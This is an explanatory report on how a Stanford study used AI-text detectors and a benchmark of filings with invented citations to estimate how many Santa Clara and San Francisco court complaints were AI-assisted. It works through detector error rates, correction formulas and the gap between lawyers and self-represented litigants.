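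Pangram acknowledges a slight rise in false positives on human writing that has gone through Google Translate. The reported rate is 0.17% for translated academic texts, against 0.02% for academic writing in English. The 0.17% represents one document out of 600, so the real rate could be noticeably higher or lower. This matters in the Bay Area, where a plaintiff might well write an account in Spanish or Vietnamese and translate it.

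A more common problem may arise when people use a chatbot to correct their English. In one set of student essays that Rajendhran and colleagues examined, Pangram 4 flagged 54.6% after a language model had made only minor corrections, and 94.3% after the model had rewritten them while keeping the content. If someone writes a truthful account in imperfect English and has ChatGPT fix it, a flag for AI use would be correct, but an opponent could still use it to suggest that a machine had made up the story.

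None of these tests used complaints by non-native speakers, so it is still unknown whether Georgetown Law's concern applies to court filings. Complaints that self-represented litigants filed before ChatGPT would be the best material for testing this.

### What a flag means for one document

Suppose a judge learns that a detector has flagged a particular complaint. The chance that the flag is right depends on the detection rate and the false positive rate, and also on how common AI-assisted complaints are in that court. If d is the detection rate, f the false positive rate and p the AI-assisted share of all complaints, then

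chance that a flag is right = (d × p) / (d × p + f × (1 − p))

The top of the fraction is the share of all complaints that the detector flags correctly. The bottom is that share plus the share of all complaints that are human-written but that it flags by mistake.

If 35% of 10,000 complaints are AI-assisted, a detector that catches 80% of AI-assisted texts and wrongly flags 1% of human ones will flag 2,800 of the 3,500 AI-assisted complaints and 65 of the 6,500 others. About 98% of its flags will be right. The table shows how that share changes if the detector wrongly flags more human texts or if AI use is rare in the court, with the detection rate held at 80%.

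| False positive rate | AI-assisted share | Correct flags | False flags | Chance that a flag is right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 35% | 2,800 | 65 | 98% |
| 1% | 5% | 400 | 95 | 81% |
| 10% | 35% | 2,800 | 650 | 81% |
| 10% | 5% | 400 | 950 | 30% |

In the last row, seven out of ten flagged complaints are human-written. Pangram's founders, Emi and Spero, measured a false positive rate of 9.24% for a competitor, Originality, in their 2024 *Technical Report on the Pangram AI-Generated Text Classifier*. They also noted that most of the texts Originality flagged would be human-written wherever AI writing was still uncommon.

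These rates are illustrative. A judge would need the real rates for complaints, at the exact settings used, and the range from 10% to 98% shows that a detector's reputation on other kinds of text is a poor substitute. Even at 98%, 65 people are wrongly suspected. A missing flag also proves little. In the first row, the detector misses 700 AI-assisted complaints, about a tenth of all the complaints it doesn't flag.

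In the third row, the detector flags 3,450 complaints, or 34.5%, close to the true share of 35%, although nearly one flag in five is wrong. The shares are close only by luck, because the 650 false flags nearly offset the 700 AI-assisted complaints the detector missed. In the fourth row, where the true share is 5%, the same detector flags 13.5%. A researcher who knows both error rates can still correct the total without knowing which flags were wrong, but that correction doesn't help a judge decide about one plaintiff.

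### The Texas case

Lawyers have nevertheless begun to bring detector results into individual cases. *The Department of Justice Is Using AI Detector Pangram Against Defense Attorneys* (Koebler, 2026) describes a federal prosecution in the Northern District of Texas. In October 2026, a jury convicted the defendant, a 70-year-old Indian immigrant named Khalwinder Bhengura, on two of three counts arising from registering and voting as a noncitizen. The court had recently begun requiring lawyers to disclose their use of generative AI, and some defense filings stated that an AI tool had helped prepare portions of them.

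Justice Department lawyers ran several defense filings through Pangram and attached the results as exhibits. They told the court that the case had turned into "defense by ChatGPT" and that they were trying to limit the effort they spent on meritless motions. The results were mixed, and Pangram did not label the filings as entirely AI-written. The government argued that most of the remaining text was quotations from evidence and court decisions, and that humans on the defense team had therefore written almost nothing of substance.

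Two of the defense lawyers, Nicole Knox and Mario Herrera, told 404 Media, which published Koebler's article, that they had used AI under time pressure after Knox had a medical emergency. Herrera called the government's phrase a label and "not a factual statement", according to Bot Mutiny's *DOJ Uses Pangram AI Detector Against Defense Attorneys* (2026), which summarizes the 404 Media report.

In the filings that had them, disclosures already established that the lawyers had used AI. The government used Pangram to show how much of the text was AI-written, which is harder to measure, and then drew a conclusion about who had done the legal thinking. Pangram does not measure who did the thinking, because a lawyer who dictated every argument and let a chatbot write the sentences could get much the same result as one who let the chatbot choose the arguments too.

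Judge Mark Pittman also criticized the defense lawyers' use of AI, calling their arguments "clearly generated by artificial intelligence" and "superficially persuasive but fundamentally meritless". He could find them meritless by reading the motions and checking the law, and could reject them on that basis whoever had written them. A high Pangram score would not have been a reason to reject good arguments.

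## How the Stanford team turned detector scores into an estimate

The detector could flag anywhere from 10% to 98% of the same complaints. To get a usable figure, the Stanford team built a benchmark, PhantomDocket, from legal documents of known origin. It then used ScoreMix to compare the scores of new complaints with the scores of those documents.

### Why old filings are not enough

Legal documents that no chatbot wrote are easy to find because courts keep filings from before ChatGPT's release on November 30, 2022. *The New Pro Se*, for example, uses a threshold calibrated on federal complaints from before generative AI.

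Documents that AI certainly helped write are harder to find. *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* could not measure how much AI writing the detectors missed, because the researchers did not know which applicants had used AI. It relied instead on earlier tests with text written entirely by AI.

A detector may do worse on real plaintiffs' AI-drafted complaints than it would on a few hundred that a chatbot generated from a legal researcher's prompts. Real plaintiffs paste in emails, ask for changes and mix the chatbot's paragraphs with their own.

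Filings with invented citations avoid much of this problem because people filed them in real cases. Stanford HAI calls the decision to use them the study's breakthrough.

### What PhantomDocket contains

PhantomDocket combines filings from the cases in Charlotin's database with a set of control filings. Focal News reports that the team used nearly 1,000 real filings in which judges had flagged fake citations. The database lists judges' decisions, so someone has to find each offending filing in the case's docket. The database had more than 2,000 entries by October 2026, so the team either copied it earlier or could not use every case.

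Liu and colleagues also found more than 1,000 filings with fabricated citations. They inserted errors into old briefs, but those briefs would be no use for testing a text detector. That test requires text written by a chatbot, which PhantomDocket supplies.

The control filings show how the detector scores human legal writing. HAI calls them "carefully crafted" but doesn't list them. They presumably include many filings from before ChatGPT, because ScoreMix compares new filings with those. The controls should also resemble the AI filings in authorship and length. Most decisions in Charlotin's database involve people without lawyers, so if lawyers wrote most of the controls, a difference in scores might partly reflect the difference between lay and professional writing. The method could then count self-represented plaintiffs as AI users because they write like laypeople. Length matters because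 Huang and colleagues found that Pangram 4's detection rate depends heavily on passage length.

HAI's article gives no detection rates for Pangram or EditLens on these filings, before or after tuning. Tuning can mean choosing a new threshold or training a detector further on legal text. Choosing a new threshold doubled Pangram's detection rate on mathematical proofs.

Researchers should tune a detector on one set of filings and test it on another. If they use the same filings for both, the detector will seem to catch more AI text, and wrongly flag less human writing, than it would on new filings. *Large Language Model Turnover Undermines Screening for Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Scientific Writing* (Nakajima and Mizuno, 2026) avoided this by setting thresholds on one group of human-written abstracts and measuring false positives on another.

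### Correcting for a detector's mistakes

A researcher who knows a detector's two error rates can correct its count with one line of algebra. The formula below, called the Rogan–Gladen estimator, is the standard correction for any imperfect test, and epidemiologists use it to estimate how common a disease is. ScoreMix's own equations may differ.

Let q be the share of complaints that the detector flags, and let p, d and f again stand for the true AI-assisted share, the detection rate and the false positive rate. Then

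q = d × p + f × (1 − p)

Solving for p gives

p = (q − f) / (d − f)

or, in words, true share = (flagged share − false positive rate) / (detection rate − false positive rate).

Suppose a detector flags 30% of complaints, wrongly flags 2% of human-written ones and catches 80% of AI-assisted ones. The true share is (0.30 − 0.02) / (0.80 − 0.02) = 0.28 / 0.78, or about 36%. This is higher than 30% because the AI-assisted complaints the detector misses outnumber the human-written ones it wrongly flags.

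The 80% detection rate would come from filings with invented citations. If the detector catches only 60% of ordinary AI-assisted complaints, the same 30% flag rate implies a true share of 0.28 / 0.58, or about 48%. So if the test filings are easier to detect than ordinary ones, the estimate will be too low.

Chance affects the estimate much less than this. With 1,000 test filings, a measured detection rate of 80% has a margin of error of about plus or minus 2.5 percentage points, which changes the estimate only within a range of 35% to 37%. Collecting another 1,000 filings with fake citations would narrow that margin, but it would not show whether those filings resemble the complaints in Santa Clara.

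The correction also becomes unreliable when a detector hardly distinguishes AI text from human text. For example, a setting might flag 98% of complaints and catch every AI-assisted one. If its false positive rate is 97%, the true share is 0.01 / 0.03, or 33%. If the rate is 96%, the share is 50%, and if it is 98%, the share is zero. No plausible set of control filings would let a researcher measure the false positive rate precisely enough to choose among these answers, so the researcher needs a setting that separates the two kinds of text reasonably well.

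### How ScoreMix uses the scores

A single threshold also wastes information, because it treats a complaint just above the line like one with the highest possible score. HAI describes ScoreMix as a way to calibrate detector output and estimate how common filings are that look more like the hallucinated filings than like those from before ChatGPT. This description and the method's name both suggest a mixture model. The general form of such a model is

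g(s) = p × a(s) + (1 − p) × h(s)

Here s is a detector score, a(s) is the share of known AI filings with that score, h(s) is the share of pre-ChatGPT filings with it, and g(s) is the share of new complaints with it. The researcher measures all three shares and looks for the value of p that makes the two sides of the equation match.

The invented numbers below show how this works with scores sorted into three bands.

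| Detector score | Filings from before ChatGPT | Filings with invented citations | New complaints |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 70% | 10% | 46% |
| Middle | 25% | 30% | 27% |
| High | 5% | 60% | 27% |

A blend of 40% AI filings and 60% old filings reproduces the last column. In the low band, for example, 0.4 × 10% + 0.6 × 70% = 46%. No other blend fits, so the estimated share is 40%. Real scores never match perfectly, so researchers usually choose the value of p that makes the observed scores most probable, which is called maximum likelihood. According to *Government AI Use as a Monitoring Primitive*, the early estimate for peer reviews at AI conferences came from a maximum-likelihood method.

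In this example, the corrected share is the same at both thresholds. Flagging only high scores gives a raw share of 27%, which corrects to (0.27 − 0.05) / (0.60 − 0.05) = 40%. Flagging middle scores as well gives a raw share of 54%, which corrects to (0.54 − 0.30) / (0.90 − 0.30) = 40%.

When different thresholds give different corrected shares, the new complaints include some that neither reference group represents well. Suppose the new complaints had 46% low scores, 40% middle and 14% high. Flagging only high scores would give a corrected share of 16%, while flagging middle scores as well would still give 40%. A large number of lightly edited complaints could produce this pattern, because they score higher than old filings but lower than raw chatbot text. Researchers who call an estimate robust should be able to show that it holds across a range of settings.

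HAI's phrase "more similar" could also describe sorting each complaint into the group it resembles more and counting the results, a simpler procedure that can give a different answer. In the table, a middle score is slightly more common among AI filings (30%) than among old ones (25%), so sorting would put every middle-scoring complaint in the AI group and produce an AI share of 54%. The mixture model gives each middle-scoring complaint a 44% chance of being AI-assisted, and the estimate adds up the chances for all complaints without classifying any of them. HAI says the method calibrates the scores and reports prevalence, which fits the mixture model better.

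### The same approach on web pages

In *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content*, Visokay, Pan and colleagues (2026) applied this kind of correction to a much larger dataset of 5.1 million web pages from 2019 to 2026. They used pages from before 2022 to estimate how often the detectors flagged human writing, and four collections of labeled text to estimate how often they missed AI writing. They estimated that about 24% of pages contained AI-generated or AI-edited text in August 2026, with a 95% credible interval of 22.9% to 24.4% that accounts for uncertainty about the detectors' error rates.

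For the years before ChatGPT, the uncorrected detector gave a substantially higher share of AI writing than the corrected estimate did, though part of the difference came from weighting the pages to represent the whole web. A researcher using the raw figures would have concluded that there was a good deal of AI writing online before most people had access to a chatbot.

Visokay and colleagues also let the error rates vary with the kind of page. An open version of Pangram produced fewer false positives than the detector Binoculars on government and university sites, but more on commercial ones. Error rates measured on one kind of legal document may likewise be wrong for another.

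The Stanford team ran five detectors on the labeled text and used two for the full analysis. The team did not count the commercial Pangram 4 as a separate source of evidence because its errors were too strongly correlated with those of the open version. Pangram and EditLens also share technology, so their agreement on court filings would be weaker confirmation than agreement between two unrelated detectors.

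### How typical are filings with invented cases?

A filing gets into PhantomDocket because someone left invented cases in it. People who don't check their citations probably don't rewrite much of the prose either, so these filings are likely to contain long stretches of unedited chatbot text. Many other people use AI more lightly or more carefully. Hicks cites an industry report that found most legal professionals use general-purpose AI tools at work, and judges have caught only a tiny fraction of them with fake citations.

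Light editing is much harder to detect. In tests by Huang and colleagues, the stronger version of EditLens caught 59% of the AI-edited passages in one test set, close to the 60% in the worked example. In another set, with texts sorted by how much AI had polished them, it caught 65% of those with major polishing, 13% with minor polishing and 8% with extremely minor polishing. None of these texts was a legal document, but light editing is probably harder to detect in complaints too.

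Some filers also change or disguise the chatbot's style. Georgetown Law cites research in which paraphrasing cut one detector's accuracy from 70.3% to 4.6%, and other work in which mixing human and machine writing also reduced accuracy. Epoch AI found that detectors missed a substantial share of AI text when the model was told to imitate a particular writer. Most plaintiffs have little reason to disguise the style, but someone who pastes in an old complaint and asks for another like it may get a similar effect by accident.

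All this would make the Stanford estimate too low as a measure of how many complaints had any AI help. It matters less for estimating how many complaints read like barely edited chatbot output, because filings with invented cases are a good benchmark for that kind of writing.

PhantomDocket could also push the estimate up. An invented citation shows that AI supplied the citation, but a person may have written the paragraphs around it. *Commit or Abstain?* (2026) mentions filings that a federal court reviewed in October 2026. Their author admitted taking propositions from a Westlaw AI tool without confirming them. Someone who uses AI this way could still write every sentence themselves. If PhantomDocket contains many such filings, some of its "AI" examples are human prose, so the measured detection rate would be too low and the correction would add too much.

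This is probably a smaller problem for self-represented litigants, who are more likely to ask a chatbot to write the whole document. The team could reduce it by excluding filings where the court's order attributes only the research to AI.

### Using briefs to judge complaints

Fake citations mostly turn up in documents that argue about the law. Bloomberg Law's *More AI-Using Litigants Getting Caught Hallucinating* (2025) found them in "briefs and other case filings" and attributed them to litigants who do not verify case law before building their briefs. Some complaints also contain them, including the one the Maine court dismissed in 2023. PhantomDocket may well include a few such complaints, but it is probably mostly briefs and motions, and the Stanford team wanted to measure AI use in complaints.

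The detection rate could be higher or lower for complaints than for briefs. An AI-written brief has pages of model-generated argument, whereas a complaint has more standard phrases and more facts from the plaintiff. If this makes AI-assisted complaints harder to detect, the estimate is too low. But a complaint's account of events is closer to ordinary prose, where detectors do best, so AI-assisted complaints could instead be easier to detect than briefs, which would make the estimate too high. HAI also says that the hallucinated filings were full of "novel telltale signs", and any that are specific to legal argument would be rarer in complaints. The best test would be to measure the detection rate separately on the complaints in PhantomDocket, even if there are only a few dozen.

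The false positive rate is easier to get right, because thousands of old complaints from the same court can serve as a baseline. Using only old briefs could make the estimate too high, since human-written complaints contain more boilerplate than human-written briefs and may score higher as a result.

HAI's finding of almost no AI use in 2022 is some evidence that the baseline suits Santa Clara complaints. ChatGPT was available for only the last month of that year, and an unsuitable baseline would probably have led the method to find AI use where there was none. The finding would be much weaker evidence if the 2022 complaints were part of the baseline, because the method would then give a figure near zero almost automatically.

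### Changes in human writing since 2022

The method uses filings from before ChatGPT as its baseline and assumes that people who do not use AI still write the same way, which may not be true. Lawyers who read AI-written text every day may pick up its phrases, and self-represented litigants may copy wording from an AI-written website. The mix of people who sue may also have changed. If more of them now lack lawyers, a baseline made mostly of lawyers' old complaints fits less well, even if no individual writes differently. Any rise in the scores of human-written complaints would make the estimate too high.

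In *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity*, Pangram and GPTZero flagged none of the older original academic abstracts, but they flagged 14.9% and 8.9%, respectively, of those from 2023 to 2025. The study does not count the recent flags as false positives, because those abstracts may have been written with AI. Pangram's rate ranged from 2.1% in chemistry to 26.6% in theology, which could reflect differences in AI use, writing style or both.

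Visokay and colleagues deal with this by letting their detectors' error rates shift after the early years, which widens the range of possible estimates. A better check for court filings would be recent complaints from lawyers who kept records showing they wrote without AI, though probably few did.

A change in writing style could explain part of the Stanford result, but only a very large change could explain all of it. In the worked example, raising the false positive rate from 2% to 10% would lower the estimated share of AI-drafted complaints from 36% to 29%. The estimate would fall to zero only if the detector flagged 30% of human-written complaints.

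### Newer models

The language models also changed between the first filings in Charlotin's database and the complaints of 2026. To measure how much such changes can affect detection, Nakajima and Mizuno had 23 versions of language models from OpenAI, Meta and Alibaba rewrite 4,000 scientific abstracts from before ChatGPT. They trained detectors on the results and set each detector's threshold to allow 1% false positives.

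Detectors trained on the same model version they were judging had a median detection rate of 99.9%. When the researchers trained detectors only on a company's earlier versions, the rate stayed above 85% for 18 of the 20 newer versions, but fell to 26.6% for GPT-5 and 3.8% for Muse-Glimmer, a Meta model. Those two differed most in vocabulary from earlier models by the same company. The commercial version of Pangram they tested wrongly flagged only one of 5,000 human-written abstracts, but it missed most of Muse-Glimmer's rewrites.

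If the PhantomDocket filings come from older models and the Santa Clara complaints from newer ones, the detector may catch fewer of the complaints than its test results suggest, which would make the estimate too low. The GPT-5 result matters most because ChatGPT is the tool courts name most often in their decisions, and few filings from before August 2025 could contain GPT-5's writing.

PhantomDocket may be fairly up to date, though. *Commit or Abstain?* counts 1,264 matters from 2026 among the 2,203 in Charlotin's database, but some of those filings date from 2025 because judges often rule weeks or months after a filing arrives. Newer models still invent citations, so their writing continues to enter the database, but models that do so less often will account for a smaller share of the database than of ordinary complaints.

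The estimate could also be too high if the detector does worse on PhantomDocket's older filings than on the 2026 complaints. This could happen with a detector tuned to current models. Nakajima and Mizuno found that detectors trained on three recent OpenAI models caught at most 0.2% of GPT-4's rewrites. Commercial detectors are trained on many models, so the effect should be smaller for them. Measuring the detection rate separately for each year of filings would show whether this affects the estimate.

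### Is the estimate conservative?

HAI calls its estimates "calibrated, robust, and conservative", where "conservative" means more likely to be too low than too high. The table shows how the result of the worked example changes under different assumptions. In that example, the detector flags 30% of complaints, and the measured error rates give an AI-drafted share of 36%. The figures are illustrative, not estimates for Santa Clara.

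| If in fact ... | The true share is |
|---|---|
| a quarter of AI-assisted complaints come from a new model that the detector always misses | 48% |
| half of AI-assisted complaints had only minor polishing, and the detector catches 13% of those | 63% |
| the detector wrongly flags 5% of human-written complaints in 2026 | 33% |
| the detector wrongly flags 10% of human-written complaints in 2026 | 29% |
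| one in five PhantomDocket filings is human-written apart from its citations | 29% |

The evidence that the estimate is too low is stronger than the evidence that it is too high. Several tests show that detectors miss much lightly edited text, and many people surely use AI that way. The estimate could plausibly be too high, but nobody has shown that the errors in that direction are large for legal writing. The detector would have to flag about 13% of human-written complaints as AI to bring the 36% in the example down to 25%.

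It is therefore fair to call the figure conservative if it stands for complaints with any AI help. The true share could still be lower, because the method has no built-in protection against a change in human style or against human-written text in PhantomDocket. The figure may also overstate the share of complaints that AI wrote on its own, since edited complaints can also resemble the hallucinated filings.

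The estimate may also miss more AI use by lawyers than by people who represent themselves. Lawyers can paste from old complaints and have the training to rewrite a chatbot's draft, while self-represented litigants are more likely to file the draft nearly unchanged. Most of the cases in Charlotin's database also involve people without lawyers, so PhantomDocket may better reflect how their AI-assisted filings score than how lawyers' filings do. If so, the method makes the gap in AI use between the two groups look wider than it is.

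## What the study found about lawyers and people without them

In Santa Clara County, complaints from people without lawyers are about twice as likely as lawyers' complaints to show signs of AI. But lawyers file far more complaints, so they probably file most of the AI-assisted ones.

### Results by court and year

Stanford HAI describes results from four state courts. The Bay Area press focused on two of them, the superior courts of Santa Clara and San Francisco counties.

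| Complaints | Year | Share with signs of AI |
|---|---|---|
| Santa Clara, all examined | 2022 | near zero |
| Santa Clara, all examined | 2026 | more than a third |
| Santa Clara, self-represented | 2024 | 19% |
| Santa Clara, self-represented | 2026 | 72% |
| Santa Clara, filed by lawyers | 2026 | about a third |
| Santa Clara and San Francisco, without debt collection | 2026 | more than a third |

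The split between lawyers and self-represented litigants comes from Focal News. Cedar News' *More people use AI in court filings, new research from Stanford shows* (2026) gives the same rise from 19% to 72%, but both outlets may have relied on the same source, so the second report adds little confirmation.

Focal News gives these percentages without margins of error. The margins depend mainly on how many complaints are behind each figure, and the self-represented group is probably small. If a sample had 500 complaints and one in ten came from self-represented people, the 72% would be based on only 50 complaints, with a sampling margin of about plus or minus 12 percentage points. ScoreMix adds some uncertainty because it works from overlapping scores. Still, a rise of 53 points is too large to be due to sampling chance, since the margin on the rise would be about 17 points with 50 complaints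 in each year.

San Francisco's share is harder to determine because KQED gives one figure for both counties, more than a third, which could describe them combined or each separately. If it is the combined share and Santa Clara's is 37%, San Francisco's must be at least 30% if each county supplied half of the complaints, or 26% if Santa Clara supplied two-thirds. San Francisco's share could be much lower only if it supplied a small part of the complaints, so Santa Clara is probably not alone in having a high share. But both counties have unusually many technology workers, and courts elsewhere may see less AI use.

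The increase was much steeper among people without lawyers. The self-represented share rose by 53 points in two years. The lawyers' share has risen by at most about 33 points since 2022, and by that much only if it started at zero.

ChatGPT had been available for more than a year when 2024 began, but only about a fifth of the complaints filed that year by people without lawyers showed signs of AI. Access to a chatbot therefore does not explain the timing by itself. Better models and growing awareness that a chatbot can write a complaint would both fit the timing more closely. Part of the rise could also come from the detector, if it recognizes writing from newer models more reliably than writing from older ones.

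### How many of the AI-assisted complaints come from lawyers

Suppose people without lawyers file 100 of every 1,000 complaints and lawyers file the other 900. If AI assists with 72% of the complaints from people without lawyers and a third of those from lawyers, the two groups would file 72 and 300 AI-assisted complaints. Those 372 complaints would be about 37% of the total, and lawyers would have filed about four-fifths of the 372.

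The proportion of one in ten is an illustration, not a count from Santa Clara. If s is the share of complaints that people without lawyers file, then

overall AI-assisted share = 0.72 × s + 0.33 × (1 − s)

The table gives the result for several values of s, using exactly one-third for lawyers.

| Self-represented share of complaints | Overall AI-assisted share | Lawyers' part of the AI-assisted complaints |
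|---|---|---|
| 5% | 35% | 90% |
| 10% | 37% | 81% |
| 17% | 40% | 69% |
| 25% | 43% | 58% |
| 32% | 46% | 50% |

In other courts, the share of people who file without a lawyer is somewhat higher than one in ten. *The New Pro Se* puts it at 16.94% of plaintiffs in federal civil cases. Shah and Levy (2026), in *Access to Justice in the Age of AI*, the study that Georgetown Law criticized, found 16.8% for fiscal year 2025. In Colorado's district civil cases, 16% of the filing parties had no lawyer. If Santa Clara resembles these courts, lawyers filed a little over two-thirds of its AI-assisted complaints.

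The headline figure of "more than a third" also limits how large the self-represented share in Santa Clara can be. People without lawyers would have to file about 32% of all complaints to account for half of the AI-assisted ones. The overall AI-assisted share would then be about 46%, which most people would call "nearly half".

The formula can also estimate the share of complaints filed by people without lawyers. If between 34% and 40% of all complaints are AI-assisted, people without lawyers file between 2% and 17% of complaints. This range is rough because the lawyers' figure is only "about a third". If that figure were 30% and the overall share were 40%, people without lawyers would file 24% of complaints, and lawyers would still have filed 57% of the AI-assisted ones.

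Stanford University (2026) estimates that at least one side lacks a lawyer in 75% of state civil cases. That figure is too high to use in the formula because it also counts defendants, who do not write complaints. Using it would give an overall AI-assisted share of 62%, far above the reported share.

Lawyers probably account for most of the growth since 2022 as well. If both groups started near zero and people without lawyers filed a tenth of complaints throughout, lawyers contributed about 30 of the 37 percentage points in the overall rise, and people without lawyers contributed about 7.

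KQED's headline that AI is drafting more lawsuits "especially for people without lawyers" is accurate about rates. Roughly seven in ten self-represented complaints from 2026 are AI-assisted. But lawyers probably filed most of the AI-assisted complaints.

*The AI justice gap solution*, an article in The Decoder about Shah and Levy's study, reports that federal cases with lawyers now produce 23% more docket entries each, which may be a sign that law firms are also using AI. This evidence is indirect, since docket entries record every filing and order in a case, and many things besides AI can lengthen a docket. The Santa Clara estimate is better evidence because it comes from the wording of the complaints.

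### Fewer alternatives

People without lawyers have more to gain from a chatbot. Georgetown Law describes AI as "the one resource they can afford" to help them through the justice system. Someone suing for the first time has no earlier complaint to work from, whereas a lawyer who has filed fifty wage claims can adapt an old one, perhaps in less time than it would take to check a chatbot's draft.

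If this explanation is right, newcomers should use AI the most. *The New Pro Se* found that AI-flagged complaints in federal courts came more often from first-time filers, which fits. But the same pattern would appear if chatbots led people to sue who otherwise would not have, since many of them would also be first-time filers.

New plaintiffs could raise the AI-assisted share even if nobody else changed how they write. Of every 100 self-represented complaints in 2024, 19 were AI-assisted and 81 were not. If people filed another 81 without AI in 2026, and all the growth came from newcomers with chatbots, it would take 208 AI-assisted complaints to reach 72%. That would make 289 self-represented complaints in total, nearly triple the number two years earlier.

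If they rose by less than that, some people who would have sued anyway must have switched to AI. The shares are consistent with any mix of switching and new lawsuits.

### Less editing

Lawyers may use AI more often than the estimate suggests but rewrite what it produces, which makes it harder to detect.

Undetected AI use by lawyers could explain the whole gap only if the detector missed far more of it than the method assumes. Suppose lawyers used AI in 72% of their complaints, the same share as people without lawyers. With a false positive rate of 2% and an assumed detection rate of 80%, as in the earlier example, the method would estimate lawyers' share at one-third only if the detector caught about 38% of their AI-assisted complaints. That is possible, since EditLens caught an even smaller share of texts with minor AI polishing. But most lawyers who use AI would have to edit its output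 heavily or use it only to touch up their own prose.

Some lawyers plainly do neither. In Bloomberg Law's *AI Slop Filings Show Lawyers Must Do More Than Check Citations*, lawyers describe receiving a proposed stipulation, a document that records what the two sides agree on, that they say AI generated. It made general statements about the case but left out details that the judge's procedures required, even though the two sides had just discussed those requirements. The lawyers who received it call such papers "the work of a bot concealed by a bar number". A few examples cannot show how common this is, especially since other lawyers are most likely to notice and write about the worst drafts.

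Editing is hard for people without lawyers because they have to recognize what is wrong with a legal document. Liu and colleagues note that self-represented litigants lack access to commercial legal databases and often do not know that AI can invent citations. *From Process to Evidence* (2026), a paper on appropriate reliance on legal AI by lawyers and litigants, found no research on whether self-represented litigants can judge the quality of AI-written legal text. It also notes that some New York judges may expect these litigants to review AI-assisted filings as carefully as a lawyer would. Self-represented litigants can correct a wrong date or a misspelled name, but they may leave the legal paragraphs as the chatbot wrote them.

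In October 2026, Charlotin's database of invented citations had 885 US entries for self-represented litigants and 587 for lawyers. If lawyers file four-fifths of AI-assisted documents, as in the illustration, then an AI-assisted document from a person without a lawyer is roughly six times as likely to appear in the database as one from a lawyer. This would be consistent with people without lawyers checking their documents less.

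But the comparison is very loose. It applies an illustration about complaints in one county to a national database of mostly federal cases, and many of the errors in that database are in briefs. Judges may also treat lawyers and people without them differently when they find a fake citation. People can check citations without changing the prose, so even a reliable sixfold difference would not show how much either group edits.

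### Templates and legal tools

A lawyer's complaint can also look mostly human to a detector even when it contains a good deal of AI writing. For example, a lawyer might file a 20-page complaint with 14 pages from the firm's old files and six pages about the facts written by a chatbot, while a self-represented plaintiff files 20 pages written entirely by a chatbot. If the detector averages its scores over the whole document, the old pages lower the lawyer's score, even though neither filer edited the chatbot's text.

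Software made for lawyers could have a similar effect. A drafting tool may start from a firm's own documents and have the model follow their style, so its output may have fewer of the usual signs of chatbot writing. The method's ability to recognize text from legal tools depends on how many examples of such text PhantomDocket contains.

Standard wording can also raise a detector's score, as the false positives on templated writing show. If a detector mistook lawyers' boilerplate for AI writing, the true share for lawyers would be below a third and the real gap would be wider. Using old complaints from the same court as the baseline would limit this error.

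### Different writers and different cases

The comparison is also between different kinds of plaintiffs. In California, companies generally need a lawyer to sue in superior court, so nearly all self-represented complaints come from individuals. The two groups also bring different types of cases, some of which use more standard wording than others. It would be fairer to compare complaints that lawyers and laypeople file over the same kind of dispute.

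The method could also misclassify lay writing as AI writing if most of its human examples came from lawyers. But a constant error of that kind would also have affected the 2024 complaints, and the estimate for that year was only 19%, so it can explain only part of the higher estimates in later years.

At the extreme, nobody without a lawyer used AI in 2024, and all 19% were human-written complaints wrongly counted as AI-drafted. If the same share of human-written complaints were miscounted in 2026, the corrected figure for that year would be (0.72 − 0.19) / (1 − 0.19), or about 65%, down from 72%. That is still nearly twice the figure for lawyers. For the error to be larger, laypeople who do not use AI would need to have changed their writing a great deal in two years.

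The near-zero estimate for 2022 covers all complaints, so it is only a limited check on whether the method wrongly counts lay writing as AI-drafted. If people without lawyers filed a tenth of the complaints and the method wrongly counted 19% of those as AI-drafted, the overall share would rise by only about two points. A 2022 estimate from self-represented complaints alone would be a much better test.

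### Which explanations the estimates can separate

The rise from 19% to 72% is good evidence against a fixed bias toward flagging laypeople's writing as AI-drafted. The shares do not show whether lawyers use AI less often, edit its output more, or mix it with standard paragraphs, because each of these would lower the estimate for lawyers in the same way. They also do not show why people without lawyers turned to AI.

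The detector scores behind the shares could help show how lawyers use AI. If many lawyers do not use AI and the rest file nearly unedited drafts, their scores should fall into two groups, one close to the scores of old filings and the other close to those of PhantomDocket's AI filings. If most lawyers use AI lightly, more scores should fall in between. Templates could also produce middling scores, but scoring each complaint paragraph by paragraph would help distinguish them from light AI editing. A mostly templated complaint would have high scores in the account of the facts and low scores in the standard paragraphs, while light AI editing throughout would produce middling scores across the document.

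Comparing recent complaints with older ones from the same law firms would show which paragraphs the lawyers had reused. Finding out how much of the remaining text they had rewritten would require seeing their drafts or asking them.

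## Which lawsuits were counted, and why leaving out debt collection matters

As KQED reports it, the headline figure covers civil lawsuits "other than debt collection cases", which leaves out a large part of the civil docket. If the Stanford team had included debt cases, a 36% share could have dropped to about 22% or risen above 60%, depending on how a few companies write their complaints.

### What a debt collection lawsuit is

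In a debt collection lawsuit, a creditor asks a court to order someone to pay an overdue debt, such as a credit card balance or a medical bill. The plaintiff may be the original lender or a debt buyer, a company that buys overdue accounts for a fraction of their value. Borrowers may therefore be sued by a company they have never heard of, according to The Journalist's Resource, a site that summarizes research for reporters. If the borrower doesn't respond, the court can enter a default judgment, which means the plaintiff wins without a ruling on the merits and can then collect from the borrower's wages or bank account.

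Debt suits grew from an estimated one in nine US civil cases in 1993 to one in four in 2013, according to Pew Charitable Trusts (2023), a nonprofit research organization. Pew's *Debt Collection Lawsuits Surge to Pre-Pandemic Highs* (2025) estimates that there were up to 4.7 million in 2022. State courts received 12.5 million civil cases in 2023, so debt suits may have made up more than a third of civil cases nationwide. Debt suits have kept rising since. Pew's *Debt Collection Lawsuits Continue to Flood State and Local Courts* (2026) reports that filings in 2025 reached 168% of their 2019 level in the county that includes Boston and 198% in St. Louis County, Missouri.

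Debt collection's share of civil cases varies widely by state. Debt suits made up 52% of the civil docket in Oregon's circuit courts in 2022 (McClendon and Kallattil, 2024, *Third-party debt collectors and debt buyers dominate Oregon’s civil courts*). In California, they make up about a quarter of civil cases (Jiménez, Johnson Raba and colleagues, 2024, *California Debt Collection Lawsuits, Geography, Credit, and Race/Ethnicity*).

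Debt suits could make up more than a quarter of the documents that the Stanford team might have examined. If 300 of every 1,000 civil cases were small claims, which start with a court form, and none of those were debt suits, then 250 debt suits would make up 36% of the remaining 700. A share of 40% is therefore a reasonable assumption for an example, but not a measured figure for Santa Clara or San Francisco.

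### A few companies and their templates

The Debt Collection Lab, a Princeton University project, tracks debt collection lawsuits by county. The figures below come from its *Santa Clara County*, *San Francisco County* and *California* pages and cover lawsuits from July 2022 to March 2025.

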